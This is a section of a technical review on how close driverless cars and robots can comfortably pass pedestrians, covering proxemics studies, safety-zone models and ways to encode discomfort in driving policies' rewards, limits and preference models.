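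Much of the variation in how close people let a robot come depends on the person and the task. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) reviews evidence that timid and nervous people want more distance and proactive people want less. Preferred distances shrink over the first one or two sessions with a robot and then stay fairly steady. People let a robot come closer when they are physically interacting with it than when it is moving through the same room. A car passing a pedestrian is more like the robot moving through the room, so distances from experiments in which people hand things to a robot are probably too small for cars.

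What people feel in the first sessions is probably at least partly uncertainty about what the robot will do. The levelling-off suggests either that people still prefer some distance once they are familiar with the robot, or that they learn as much as they are going to learn in a couple of sessions.

The direction a robot comes from also affects comfort, but the results conflict. Participants in *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025) wanted more distance from a robot that approached from the front, and the study proposes a lopsided zone larger than Hall's. Other participants have been least comfortable with a robot passing behind them, where they could hear it but not see it. Context may explain some of these conflicts. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues point out in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* that researchers have neglected context, and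 they designed a preregistered experiment on two parts of it, room size and how much else the person has to think about.

### Hall's zones as a score

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) turns Hall's zones into a benchmark score. In 320 runs, eight navigation programs each drove a small wheeled robot five times through each of eight situations, such as overtaking someone in a corridor or crossing a room while people walked about. Cameras tracked the robot and the people, and the score is the percentage of the run that the robot spent in each of the four zones around the closest person. The benchmark also records the smallest edge-to-edge distance between the robot and a person.

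Thirty volunteers rated the programs from 1 to 5 for safety, friendliness, naturalness (how smoothly the robot moved) and foresight. In the overtaking runs, the basic version of a planner called MPPI came within 0.23 m of the person on average. The volunteers gave it 3.6 for naturalness but only 1.8 for safety. The other seven programs stayed at least 0.37 m away and received safety ratings between 3.4 and 4.0.

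People outside a robot can find its motion smooth and still dislike how close it comes, as they might with a car that passes at 0.2 m and gets full marks for comfort. The ratings drop somewhere between 0.37 and 0.23 m, which also suggests where the boundary lies. The Grenoble study couldn't show this because it tested nothing between 0.2 and 1.2 m. The evidence is weak, though, because each program had only five overtaking runs, one of the basic planner's runs failed, and Trepella and colleagues treat most differences between programs as tendencies. Their definition of safety also includes not intruding on personal space, so the volunteers may have been rating closeness directly. The robot also never went faster than 0.6 m/s, about half of walking pace.

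Keeping more distance didn't always earn a robot a better rating. When the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as a person came out of it, the basic planner came within 0.50 m of the person and got the best overall rating, 3.85. A more cautious program kept 0.83 m away and got the worst, 2.38. It tended to stop at the corner just as the person appeared, and it reached its goal in only one of five runs. The volunteers gave it a respectable 3.62 for safety but the lowest possible mark for naturalness. Trepella and colleagues conclude that people care about more than distance, and the same is probably true of passengers in a car that freezes in front of pedestrians.

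None of the eight programs was a learned policy. Trepella and colleagues had meant to include policies trained by reinforcement learning, but most of those trained with social costs worked badly outside simulation, and a popular one was too slow on the robot's computer.

#### The same score applied to a car

Time in zone would at least detect the close pass that TTC misses. Suppose a car 4 m long passes a pedestrian with 0.2 m of clearance while he walks the other way at 5 km/h. The gap is under 0.45 m, Hall's intimate zone, from just before the front of the car reaches him until just after the back passes. During that time, the car moves about 4.8 m relative to him. The table compares the resulting time in zone with how often viewers in Grenoble said "stop" at this clearance.

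| Car | Time in the intimate zone | Share of a 20-second scene | "Stop" responses in Grenoble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 0.9 s | 4% | 65.8% |
| 7.5 km/h | 1.4 s | 7% | 68.4% |
| Parked | 3.5 s | 17% | 11.8% |

At a clearance of 1.2 m, the time in the intimate zone would be zero at every speed, so the score distinguishes the two passes. But the parked car gets the worst score, even though viewers minded it least. A policy could also improve its score by driving past people faster, or by waiting elsewhere so that the close pass made up a smaller part of the run. Rewarding faster passes is hardly a problem with a robot limited to 0.6 m/s, but it would be a serious one with a car. The benchmark's other measure, the smallest distance, avoids this problem.

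### How far people want to be from vehicles

There is little research on how much distance pedestrians prefer to keep from vehicles. In *Larger distances from larger vehicles*, Pazhoohi, Choi and Kingstone (2021) showed 44 people three-dimensional vehicles in virtual reality and had them place each one at the distance that felt most comfortable. People wanted more distance from larger vehicles, and more from the front of a vehicle than from the back. Shorter people kept further away than taller people, regardless of the vehicle.

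People may prefer more room in front of a vehicle because they are thinking about where it could go next, and most vehicles drive forwards. The preference could equally be social, because people also keep more distance in front of another person than behind one, and the front of a car can look like a face. The effect of size is similarly ambiguous, since a larger vehicle would do more damage in a collision but also fills more of the view.

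*Podscape* (2024) covers a setting closer to a shared street. It put ten people in virtual reality among pods, which are slow driverless vehicles for places like museums and shopping malls, and varied the number of pods, how they were grouped, whether they carried passengers and where the participant was. Participants' comfort depended on a sense of control, room to move about, the passengers' awareness and the behaviour of other pedestrians. Luchak (2024), in *Exploring Comfortable Coexistence with Autonomous Pods in Pedestrian Spaces*, presents the same factors as initial insights, and a sample of ten can support little more than that.

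If these people are typical, a fixed clearance doesn't account for whether a person can step away. Standing in a one-metre gap between a pod and a wall may feel worse than standing half a metre from a pod in the open, though neither study tested that comparison.

Golchoubian and colleagues surveyed people about behaviour and didn't measure distances, but the answers from the 57 people who imagined being pedestrians help explain why a nearby vehicle can be uncomfortable. The cart in the survey had a top speed of 9.5 mph, about the same as the faster car in Grenoble. If it was stuck behind them, most said they would move out of its way, even with people on one side and pylons on the other. Their reasons included discomfort at being followed (seven mentions) and the risk of being hit (six). Participants said an approach from behind would worry them most.

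The survey result is compatible with the larger distances that Pazhoohi and colleagues found at the front of a vehicle, because it concerns which way the person faces, while theirs concerns which end of the vehicle faces the person. A cart coming up from behind has its front towards someone who can't see it, so it is uncomfortable for both reasons.

#### Virtual distances and real ones

Comparing the vehicle studies with the robot studies is risky because most of the vehicle evidence comes from virtual reality headsets, while much of the robot evidence comes from real machines. *Effects of appearance and gender on pre-touch proxemics in virtual reality* reviews work in which people kept larger distances from a virtual robot than from a physical one. *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* reports that people underestimate distances in a headset, especially beyond 1 m, which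 is a likely reason for the difference.

If someone found that people want 2 m from a virtual car and 1 m from a real robot, part of the difference could be due to the virtual reality headset. A fair comparison would put a car and a robot on the same street, either virtual or real, and have the same people judge both.

### The physical trust requirement

Camara and Fox have a theory of why Hall's zones are the size they are, with formulas meant to cover people, robots and cars. It is based on what they call the physical trust requirement, which applies when a person is in the path of something approaching and only the other party can still decide whether the two collide. This requirement depends on positions, speeds and reaction times, not on how trusting the person feels.

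The requirement divides the space between them into three regions:

- In the crash zone, the two are so close that neither can prevent a collision.
- In the trust zone, the other party can still stop, but the person can't get out of the way in time.
- In the escape zone, the person has time to get clear without any help.

The edge of the crash zone is the other party's stopping distance. If it approaches at speed v₂ and takes time t₂ to react, it covers v₂ × t₂ before it starts to brake. Friction then limits how hard it can slow down, to μ × g, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravity. Braking from v₂ at that rate takes a distance of v₂² / (2μg), so

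d_crash = v₂ × t₂ + v₂² / (2μg)

The edge of the escape zone depends on how long the person needs. The person takes t₁ to react and then has to cross the other party's width, w, at walking speed v₁. The other party keeps coming during that time, so

d_escape = v₂ × (t₁ + w / v₁)

A car travelling at 15 km/h (4.17 m/s) needs 5.1 m to stop if its driver reacts in 1 second and the friction coefficient is 1. It covers 4.17 m while the driver reacts and 0.89 m while braking. A pedestrian who reacts in 1.5 seconds and walks at 1.1 m/s needs 3.3 seconds to cross a width of 2 m, and the car covers 13.8 m in that time. If the car is between 5.1 and 13.8 m away, the pedestrian cannot get clear before it arrives and depends on it to brake.

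If the car slows to 1.1 m/s, as if it were a second pedestrian, and the formulas and other values stay the same, the model's crash zone ends at 1.16 m and its trust zone at 3.65 m. These are within 4% of the outer limits of Hall's personal zone (1.2 m) and social zone (3.6 m).

In their extension to robots, Camara and Fox made the walking case more realistic by dropping the braking term, reasoning that a walker can stop at once, and replacing the car's width with the combined widths of the two people. With a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, a walking speed of 1.1 m/s and a width of 1.19 m for each person, they get distances of 1.21 m and 3.59 m, both within 1% of Hall's.

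| Who or what approaches | Edge of crash zone | Edge of escape zone |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 15 km/h | 5.1 m | 13.8 m |
| Car at walking speed | 1.16 m | 3.65 m |
| Walker, extended model | 1.21 m | 3.59 m |
| PR2, a robot about 1.4 m tall, at 1.0 m/s | 0.50 m | 2.54 m |
| NAO, a robot about 0.6 m tall, at 0.3 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.76 m |

#### Does the fit test the theory?

The 1% fit is almost no evidence for the theory. Camara and Fox say that they found the reaction time and the width by optimisation. When both people walk at the same speed v, react in the same time t and have the same width w, the extended formulas become

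d_crash = v × t

d_escape = v × t + 2w

These two equations have two adjustable numbers, so they can match any two distances as long as the second is larger. A reaction time of 1.09 seconds and a width of 1.2 m reproduce Hall's figures exactly. If Hall had drawn his boundaries at 0.8 m and 3.0 m, 0.73 seconds and 1.1 m would have matched them equally well.

The fitted values could still support the theory if they were realistic. The reaction time of 1.1 seconds is realistic, but the width of 1.19 m is more than double most people's shoulder width. With a body 0.5 m wide, the escape distance falls to 2.2 m, well short of 3.6 m. Camara and Fox justify the larger width by linking it to Hall's intimate and personal zones. But the personal zone ends at 1.2 m, so the model uses one number from Hall's scheme to reproduce another.

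The earlier 4% fit has the same weakness, though milder, because it requires a second pedestrian 2 m wide. The improvement from 4% to 1% also means little, because rounding Hall's original boundary of 4 feet (1.22 m) to 1.2 m already introduces an error of more than 1%.

A proper test would measure reaction times and widths independently, then use them to predict distances that played no part in setting those values. The robot predictions are a step in that direction. The PR2's predicted crash zone of 0.50 m falls within the 0.4 to 0.6 m that people keep from a humanoid of similar height, and Camara and Fox regard the match as close. However, they assume that a robot reacts in 0.5 seconds, less than half the human time. Because the PR2 moves at 1 m/s, its crash distance in metres equals the assumed reaction time in seconds. With a human reaction time, the prediction would have been 1.1 m,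 about the same as for a person.

They also compare how far the trust zone extends relative to the crash zone. The ratio of the two edges is 3 for two people and about 5 for the robots, which they offer as an explanation of why people might be friendlier with humanoids than with human strangers. In the walking version of the model the robot's speed cancels out of this ratio:

d_escape / d_crash = (t₁ + total width / v₁) / t₂

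The higher ratio therefore comes mostly from the same assumed half-second. (The paper gives 4.62 for the PR2, but its own distances give 5.1.)

The original formulas fit real traffic less well. In two public sets of recordings of pedestrians deciding whether to cross in front of a car, the pedestrians' decisions implied boundaries roughly two to three times as far away as the formulas put them. People may sensibly want a margin beyond the bare minimum, but then the formulas don't give the size of the space they want.

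#### What it implies for a passing car

The formulas measure distance along the path of whatever is approaching, so they don't give a sideways clearance. A man walking past a car on a parallel line is not in its path and has nothing to escape from. The extended model handles other walking directions by counting only the part of his speed that takes him across the car's path, and it assumes he can't turn. If he is in the car's path and walking straight towards it, that part is zero and the escape distance becomes infinite, though a real person would step aside.

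Every term also contains v₂, so the zones vanish when the other party stands still. This fits the parked car in Grenoble, but not the robot receptionist, which people stood up to 2 m away from although it never moved, or the vehicles that people positioned at a comfortable distance in the study by Pazhoohi and colleagues. People evidently keep some of their distance from machines for reasons other than the time needed to get out of the way.

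The model leaves out passengers, but the idea is still useful for thinking about them. A pedestrian can reach the escape zone by keeping a good distance, but a passenger in a driverless car has no escape zone, because at any distance only the car or the pedestrian can act. The available comparison of the two roles suggests that pedestrians want the wider margin, even though being unable to act would be a reason for passengers to want it.

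### What changes when the machine is a car

#### Who feels the discomfort

A robot can make the people it approaches uncomfortable, but a vehicle can also make its passengers uncomfortable. Golchoubian and colleagues showed the same sketches of a cart to people who imagined themselves as either pedestrians or passengers. When the cart came up behind a stream of people walking the same way, pedestrians felt less safe than passengers, whether the cart followed the crowd or signalled to be let through. Passengers also felt safer than pedestrians when the cart stopped for a child.

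Passengers also found it more dangerous, less appropriate and less comfortable for the cart to ask for a way through than to follow along, while pedestrians' answers showed no significant difference between the two. This is some of the better evidence for Ferrier-Barbut and colleagues' suggestion that passengers dislike imposing on people, though the passengers' answers reflect concern about danger as well as manners.

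If pedestrians are stricter judges than passengers, a clearance that satisfies them would usually satisfy passengers too. Nobody has shown this for clearance, since the sketches didn't vary it. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, people judge a car's yielding from both a passenger's and a pedestrian's point of view. The same design would work for close passes at several clearances.

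When a vehicle carries a passenger, giving way to others also affects that passenger. Singamaneni and colleagues want a socially aware robot to be ready to compromise its own task when it gets in people's way. A delivery robot that waits for a minute delays a parcel, but a car that waits delays its passenger, who may be annoyed by the wait and uncomfortable with the close pass that would have avoided it.

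#### Protection by bodywork

The robot studies can't show how a door and a window affect a passenger's comfort zone, because robots have no interior. Passengers may feel protected by a car's bodywork, but this is only a conjecture to explain the low stop rate in the parked car at Grenoble. People on benches and at café tables usually don't mind others walking past, so someone sitting still without a car around them might have objected just as rarely.

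Driving an open golf cart and a closed car past the same pedestrian at the same clearances would show whether bodywork makes passengers feel protected. If it does, passengers in the open cart should object more, especially when the pedestrian is on their side.

#### Speed and mass

A 20 kg robot moving at 0.6 m/s has about 4 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500 kg car at 15 km/h has about 13,000. Being bumped by the robot is a nuisance, but being bumped by the car can break a leg. This difference very likely affects how much room people want.

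Direct evidence for such an effect is scarce. Pazhoohi and colleagues found that size matters, but they didn't separate it from weight. In the Grenoble study, whether the car was moving mattered, but doubling its speed made no clear difference. The drivers Rasch and colleagues observed left about the same clearance at all speeds. People who stand still while a robot passes slowly rate their comfort fairly high, even when the gap is well under half a metre. That could be because the robot is slow, because it is light, or because people don't mind anything harmless coming that close.

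Comfortable distances from slow robots are most safely treated as a lower limit for cars. If people object to a light robot at 0.23 m, they are unlikely to be comfortable with a car that close.

#### Lanes and traffic rules

Robots in lobbies have no lanes to follow, but Golchoubian and colleagues found that people apply traffic rules to a cart even indoors, at least when several pedestrians are around. In a corridor where everyone was walking the same way, the most common reason participants gave for where the cart should go was that faster vehicles belong on the left (37 mentions). With a single pedestrian, the pedestrian group had no clear preference for which side the cart passed on, although participants strongly preferred the right when passing another person on foot.

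The answers came from people in the United States and Canada who were looking at drawings. They support the idea that people apply road rules to vehicles. Those rules may also change how closeness feels, so that a passenger is less bothered by a pedestrian half a metre away on a pavement than by one at the same distance in a shared street. That seems likely to me, since in ordinary driving cars often pass people on narrow pavements and few passengers flinch, but none of these studies tested it.

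#### Social signals

Robots can speak, turn their heads and seem shy or outgoing, and *Come Closer* tested whether a robot's personality changes how near people stand to it. Cars have fewer signals, mostly to show where the car is about to go. In the cart survey, people felt safer when a cart signalled before crossing in front of them, and when it showed a turn with flashing lights or by projecting its path on the floor. When a cart was about to cross in front of them, they also felt safer if it slowed or stopped than if it steered around them at the same speed.

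All of this concerns people outside the vehicle. Passengers rated the flashing lights even higher than the projected path, so signals matter to them too, but perhaps because a signal shows them that the cart is operating competently. The importance of passengers' awareness in *Podscape* suggests that the passenger can also be a signal. A pedestrian may be somewhat reassured to see that a passenger has noticed him. It is unknown whether being seen reassures the passenger, and the Grenoble films don't help answer this because the pedestrian looked straight ahead.

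#### Measuring from a body or from a hull

Where the measurement starts matters little for a small robot, because its centre and edge are perhaps 25 cm apart, but it matters much more for a car. When the Grenoble car passed the pedestrian with 0.2 m of clearance, the middle of the car was about 1.3 m from the middle of his body. This pass is deep inside Hall's intimate zone when measured between edges, but in the social zone when measured between centres. Even someone touching the front bumper would be about 2 m from the car's centre.

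Trepella and colleagues measure the gap from edge to edge, which is the method to copy. The Grenoble stop rates support using this method for passengers too, although they can't show why people judge the gap from the side of the car.

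## Writing discomfort into a driving policy's objective

After measuring the gap between a car and a pedestrian, engineers still have to decide how to use that measurement in training. They can add a reward penalty that grows as the gap shrinks, prohibit passes below a minimum clearance, train a model on people's ratings or choices to learn which passes they dislike, or let riders choose a driving style. Each option requires different data and can fail in different ways, and a policy may not need any of them.

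### Outcomes that rewards leave out

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten allowed a comparison between the total reward for crashing halfway to the destination and the total for staying parked, and in seven of those nine, crashing scored higher. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver in the US.

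Knox and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks for rewards, and two of them apply directly to closeness. One is for missing outcomes, because anything left out has no effect on the reward. Their example is a reward that counts progress but not the passenger's experience, which can produce harsh acceleration and jerk. The other is for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually leads to good results instead of the results themselves. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for staying near the lane centre and for keeping away from other vehicles. A policy may earn more of these rewards while doing worse at what the designer wanted.

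If passengers dislike passing close to people, even when there is no risk of a crash, their discomfort is an outcome that a collision-only reward omits, and it belongs in the reward. A clearance penalty measures that discomfort only indirectly, since a policy could keep 1.2 m from everyone and still alarm its passengers by swerving late. If clearance matters only because it prevents crashes, the penalty is reward shaping, and a realistic collision penalty with realistic simulated pedestrians should make it unnecessary.

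Since 2021, researchers have developed a way to check a reward against people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person looks at pairs of drives and says which one is better, and the coefficient compares those choices with the reward's totals. In its simplest form it is:

(matching pairs − mismatched pairs) / all pairs

A reward that ranks eight out of ten pairs of trajectories the way the person did has a trajectory alignment coefficient of 0.6. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people who could see this number while tuning a reward produced more successful policies and reported 30% less mental workload, though they still made 40 rounds of changes. The same paper turns the coefficient into a training loss, so a model can learn a reward directly from people's choices. *Automated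 Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) has a language model draft rewards for a racing game and uses the coefficient to discard bad drafts before training.

These tools would have detected the rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked. They can detect a missing clearance term only if someone includes pairs of drives that differ in clearance. If the pairs differ only in progress and crashes, a reward with no clearance term can still score a perfect 1.

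### A penalty that grows as the gap shrinks

Suppose a car meets a man at a narrow stretch of a shared street. It can drive on and pass him at 0.2 m. It can slow down, lose 2 seconds and meet him where the street is a little wider, at 0.6 m. Or it can stop before the narrow stretch and lose 6 seconds while he walks past at 1.2 m. Let the policy minimise

cost = delay + w × (1 − c / 1.2)²

where c is the clearance in metres. The second term applies only below 1.2 m and only while the car is moving. The weight w is in seconds: it is the delay that would be as bad as brushing past someone with no gap at all. The formula and the delays are invented for this example.

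| Weight w | Pass at 0.2 m | Slow, pass at 0.6 m | Wait | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6 | Pass |
| 10 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 6 | Slow |
| 30 | 20.8 | 9.5 | 6 | Wait |

The car drives on if the weight w is below 4.5, slows if it is between 4.5 and 16, and waits if it is above 16. If the penalty were not squared, the car would slow only for weights between 6 and 8. The Grenoble results can't show which penalty shape is right.

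Engineers usually choose such weights by trial and error, which is how all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards. Asking passengers how long they would wait to avoid a close pass would be better. If half of them would accept a 6-second wait to avoid the pass at 0.2 m and half would not, w is about 8.6. None of the passenger experiments included this question.

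#### Stuck in a crowd

Now suppose that people keep coming, and the car needs the narrow stretch to stay empty for 6 seconds. If pedestrians arrive at random, q of them per second on average, the expected wait for a gap of g seconds is

wait = (e^(q × g) − q × g − 1) / q

| One pedestrian every | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 30 s | 0.6 s |
| 6 s | 4.3 s |
| 2 s | 32 s |
| 1 s | 6.6 minutes |

With one pedestrian a second, driving through means passing about six people at 0.2 m, which adds a penalty of about 4.2 × w, where w is the weight on discomfort. At a weight of 30, the penalty is 125, well below the 396 seconds of waiting, so the car drives through. At a weight of 100, the penalty is 417, so the car waits.

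Simulated training makes freezing more likely because it usually ends each drive after a set time. If drives end after 60 seconds and arriving earns no bonus, a car that never moves loses at most 60. Any discomfort weight above about 14 then keeps the car from moving, including the weight of 30 that only made it considerate toward one man.

Real pedestrians also respond to the car. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) reviews evidence from a questionnaire, video analysis and modelling that people may take advantage of a vehicle once they learn it always gives way. In the extreme case, everyone steps out in front of the vehicle and it makes no progress, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The review models the encounter as a game of chicken in which both sides lose time by slowing and lose far more by colliding. The vehicle's best strategy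 in this game is to yield most of the time but not always, so that pedestrians have a reason to let it through.

The review suggests that a vehicle could threaten a pedestrian with "some smaller negative utility" instead of a collision. The discomfort of a close approach is an obvious candidate. A clearance penalty would discourage the policy from using that threat. This would probably benefit the passenger, since an approach close enough to unsettle the pedestrian is likely to unsettle the passenger as well.

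### A test on simulated robots

Nobody seems to have trained a car with a penalty of this kind and then put passengers in it. The closest test is a simulation with robots. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, trained them to cross a crowd of 15 simulated people, using a reward built on Hall's zones:

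1. Each person gets a field of discomfort made of four overlapping bumps, centred 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m away. The bumps have heights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so closer places cost more.
2. The fields of all visible people add up, and a formula squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.
3. A weighted average over the 5 m around the robot gives a single cost, C.
4. At each step the robot receives −15 × (the change in C), so it loses reward by moving into crowded space and gains reward by leaving it.

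Soualhi and colleagues added this term to two existing navigation methods, AttnGraph and MultiSoc. They compared it with no social term, a distance-based term and a term based on how fast the robot and a person approach each other. They trained each version three times, for ten million steps each time, then ran 100 tests in each of two settings: people crossing a circle and people walking in a corridor. The table shows the change from no social term to the new one.

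| Method and setting | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions | Travel time | Smallest distance | Time within 0.45 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, circle | 83% → 87% | 13% → 12% | +4% | 0.48 → 0.65 m | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| MultiSoc, circle | 88% → 89% | 11% → 10% | +9% | 0.48 → 0.58 m | 12.5% → 9.2% |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72% → 74% | 27% → 23% | +8% | 0.16 → 0.67 m | 10.9% → 5.5% |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 60% → 80% | 38% → 20% | +17% | 0.19 → 0.71 m | 10.1% → 8.2% |

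In all four cases, robots with the new term had the largest minimum distance and the highest success rate, and they also moved with less jerk. In three of the four, robots with the distance-based term had a lower success rate than robots with no social term. Raising the weight on the new term widened the gaps further, but beyond some point fewer robots reached their goals, as in the invented example.

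Adding a comfort term doesn't have to make a policy less safe, at least for robots that collide in more than a tenth of their runs. A car that almost never hits anyone has much less to gain. The distances and times come only from successful runs, and no person rated the robots. The robots could also move sideways instantly, which a car can't do.

The formula penalizes the change in C, so without discounting, a robot that passes close to someone is penalized on the way in and recovers the full penalty on the way out. The discount factor of 0.99 leaves a net penalty of at most 0.15 per step, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The average in step 3 is also very broad. Its weighting falls by only about 6% between 0.2 and 1.2 m from the robot, so C mostly measures how crowded the surroundings are. The term evidently helped the robots learn to avoid crowds. An engineer adapting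 the formula for a car who wants a larger penalty for a pass at 0.2 m than for one at 1.2 m should base the penalty on the clearance itself and apply it once per pass. A per-second penalty would reward speed, as the time-in-zone score does.

### A minimum clearance

With a hard limit, no one has to choose a penalty weight. Before each decision, the software removes every action that would bring the moving car within a set distance of a person, and the policy chooses from the rest. In their work on acceleration limits, Rothenhäusler and colleagues make the general case for this method, pointing out that a penalty makes violations rarer but never rules them out.

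Their guarantee doesn't carry over to clearance, though. A car controls its own acceleration, but a pedestrian can close the gap by stepping sideways. The rule can stop the car from narrowing the gap, but it must also specify what the car does when someone else narrows it. Stopping is the natural choice, given how few people in Grenoble objected to the parked car.

A hard limit on passing distance needs only one number, but the wrong number can make a street impassable. In an alley 3 m wide, a car 1.73 m wide and a person 0.5 m across can be at most 0.77 m apart, so a car with a 1.2 m minimum could never pass anyone there. Crowds make the problem worse, because a hard limit acts like an infinite weight and the car must wait however long it takes for the way to clear. If two pedestrians a second arrive at the narrow stretch, the expected wait for 6 clear seconds is almost 23 hours.

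*SAATT Nav* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) combines distance rules and a penalty in a simulated powered wheelchair, which carries a rider as a car does. The chair slows within about 1 m of a pedestrian and stops within about 0.6 m, but only if a language model has predicted that the pedestrian will hurry or give way. If the model predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed, the chair keeps its normal speed, however close the pedestrian is.

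The wheelchair's penalties also show how odd hand-picked weights can be. The wheelchair loses 100 points for entering the space between two people in conversation and 50 points for every tenth of a second of a collision, so on the penalties alone, entering that space is as bad as a fifth of a second of contact.

### Learning from people's judgements

Instead of writing a formula for discomfort, engineers can fit one to people's choices. Passengers watch or experience two passes, A and B, and say which they prefer. A model gives each pass a score u, and training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices likely under

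probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If 80% of people choose A, its score should be about 1.4 higher than B's. With pairs that vary in clearance, speed, delay and the pedestrian's behaviour, the model could learn how people trade these off. This is the most promising of the four options because nobody has to guess the shape of the penalty. But it needs by far the most data, and the answers depend heavily on who is judging and what they are asked.

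#### Raters outside the car

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult driving situations from Waymo's logs. For part of the collection, trained raters scored each of three possible five-second paths per situation from 0 to 10. They took off 2 points for problems with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A near miss counts as a safety problem, so a rater could mark down a very close pass. But none of the five criteria covers how the passenger feels, and a path that slows the car as a courtesy may lose a point for overly conservative braking.

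The benchmark compares a policy's path with the rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds ahead. A path gets the same score as a rated one if it stays within a speed-dependent tolerance of it. For a car at 15 km/h, the sideways tolerance is 0.64 m at 3 seconds and 1.16 m at 5 seconds. If raters gave 10 to a path with 0.8 m of clearance at 3 seconds, a policy that leaves 0.2 m there can also get 10. If the car passes something at 2 seconds, neither comparison covers that moment.

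Xu and colleagues' formula takes the best score that any of the three rated paths offers, so the policy could keep its 10 even if the raters had marked down the path it took. *NTR* (2026), which still used the benchmark in May 2026, describes the rule differently. In its version the nearest rated path decides the score, so the raters' low mark would count.

One entrant, Poutine, has already used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning. It reached 7.99, the highest of the results that Xu and colleagues discuss. If the score fails to account for clearance, that omission carries over into the training of policies that use it as a reward.

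#### Drivers who prefer to overtake

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tuned a driving policy towards an "aggressive" style. They selected 4,489 clips of such driving, partly using records of drivers taking over from the software, and rewarded the policy for staying close to the human paths. Five professional annotators then compared the original and tuned policies' plans in 199 situations where the original had been furthest from the style. They judged that the tuned policy matched the style at least as well as the original 75% of the time.

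In one example, pedestrians or cyclists are ahead of the car, next to a parked vehicle, and another vehicle is coming the other way. The original policy follows them, while the tuned one pulls into the opposite lane to pass. The tuned policy behaves as Li and colleagues intended, but their annotators judged whether a plan was aggressive, not whether they would enjoy sitting in the car. The passengers in Golchoubian and colleagues' cart survey preferred to stay behind a pedestrian when there was no room to pass.

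The word "preference" can mislead in other ways. The preference term in the reward of *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) measures how close a path is to a safe example and how far it is from a risky one, without using anyone's stated preferences.

#### Taking the wheel as a way of saying "stop"

The judgements most like those in the stop procedure come from people who take over from the car. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 takeovers from cars driving under supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In one, the car was leaving too little room for a sanitation worker who had entered its path.

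Takeovers are unreliable evidence because some drivers intervene when the car's plan was fine and others intervene late. A policy that copies the recordings therefore learns to react late. Ren and colleagues generated alternatives by moving each human correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the car's own plans. They trained a second network to score all of these, encouraging low scores for what the car had done before a takeover. An alternative that scored clearly higher than the recording replaced it as the example to imitate. In 587 reconstructed scenes, the original policy succeeded 70.9% of the time, one that copied the takeovers directly 75.3%, and the new one 81.6%.

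Success here means a valid path with no collisions, so the results don't show whether the new policy gives people more room. The method could still suit proximity discomfort well, because it starts corrections earlier, which reduced perceived risk in the Nantes simulator. A driverless taxi has no supervisor at the wheel, but passengers could signal discomfort by pressing a button.

### Styles that riders select

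A policy can also train with several rewards at once and let the rider set the balance:

reward = basic driving + w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency adjustable. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) switches between entire reward functions depending on whether the passenger asks for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. *PersonaDrive* (Lee et al., 2026) describes imaginary passengers by how hurried they are and how much they care about ride quality. Twenty-one raters found that the resulting paths matched the descriptions.

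Selectable driving styles need data for every setting, and so far the settings don't include how close the car gets to others. In the first of these systems, "comfort" means gentle changes in speed, steering and throttle. Lee and colleagues define a low-comfort passenger as someone who tolerates rough driving. A rider who dislikes close passes could therefore choose "comfort" and still get a car that smoothly passes pedestrians at 0.2 m.

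A slider that lets riders set the car's clearance would be easy to add, but new riders wouldn't know where to set it, and pedestrians would have no control over it. A rider in a hurry could save time by letting the car pass uncomfortably close to a pedestrian. The slider should therefore only increase clearance above a minimum that takes pedestrians into account.

### The case against a separate objective

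The simplest objection to a hand-written discomfort term is that imitation may have solved the problem already. Human drivers in Rasch and colleagues' recordings left pedestrians 0.9 to 2 m of clearance on average, and a policy that copies many such drivers should leave about the same. On this view, a hand-written term could only interfere.

This is probably right for ordinary streets. It is less convincing for unusual situations, such as the sanitation worker in Chinese traffic, since that policy had also learned from a lot of expert driving. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) suggests a reason. Each recorded scene shows one human path but not how much worse the alternatives would have been. The paper fills this gap with benchmark scores, which have no clearance term. Later training can also undo good driving behavior if close passes score as well as wide ones. An engineer who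 relies on imitation should at least measure the policy's clearances before and after such training.

A second objection is that discomfort may fade as people get used to driverless cars, so the policy would end up slowing down unnecessarily. People let robots come closer after a session or two, but then the distance levels off. In Chemnitz, discomfort in a simulated city ride was about the same a year later. Neither result involved repeated close passes in a car, so the objection could still be correct. That possibility is a good reason to make the weight on discomfort easy to lower.

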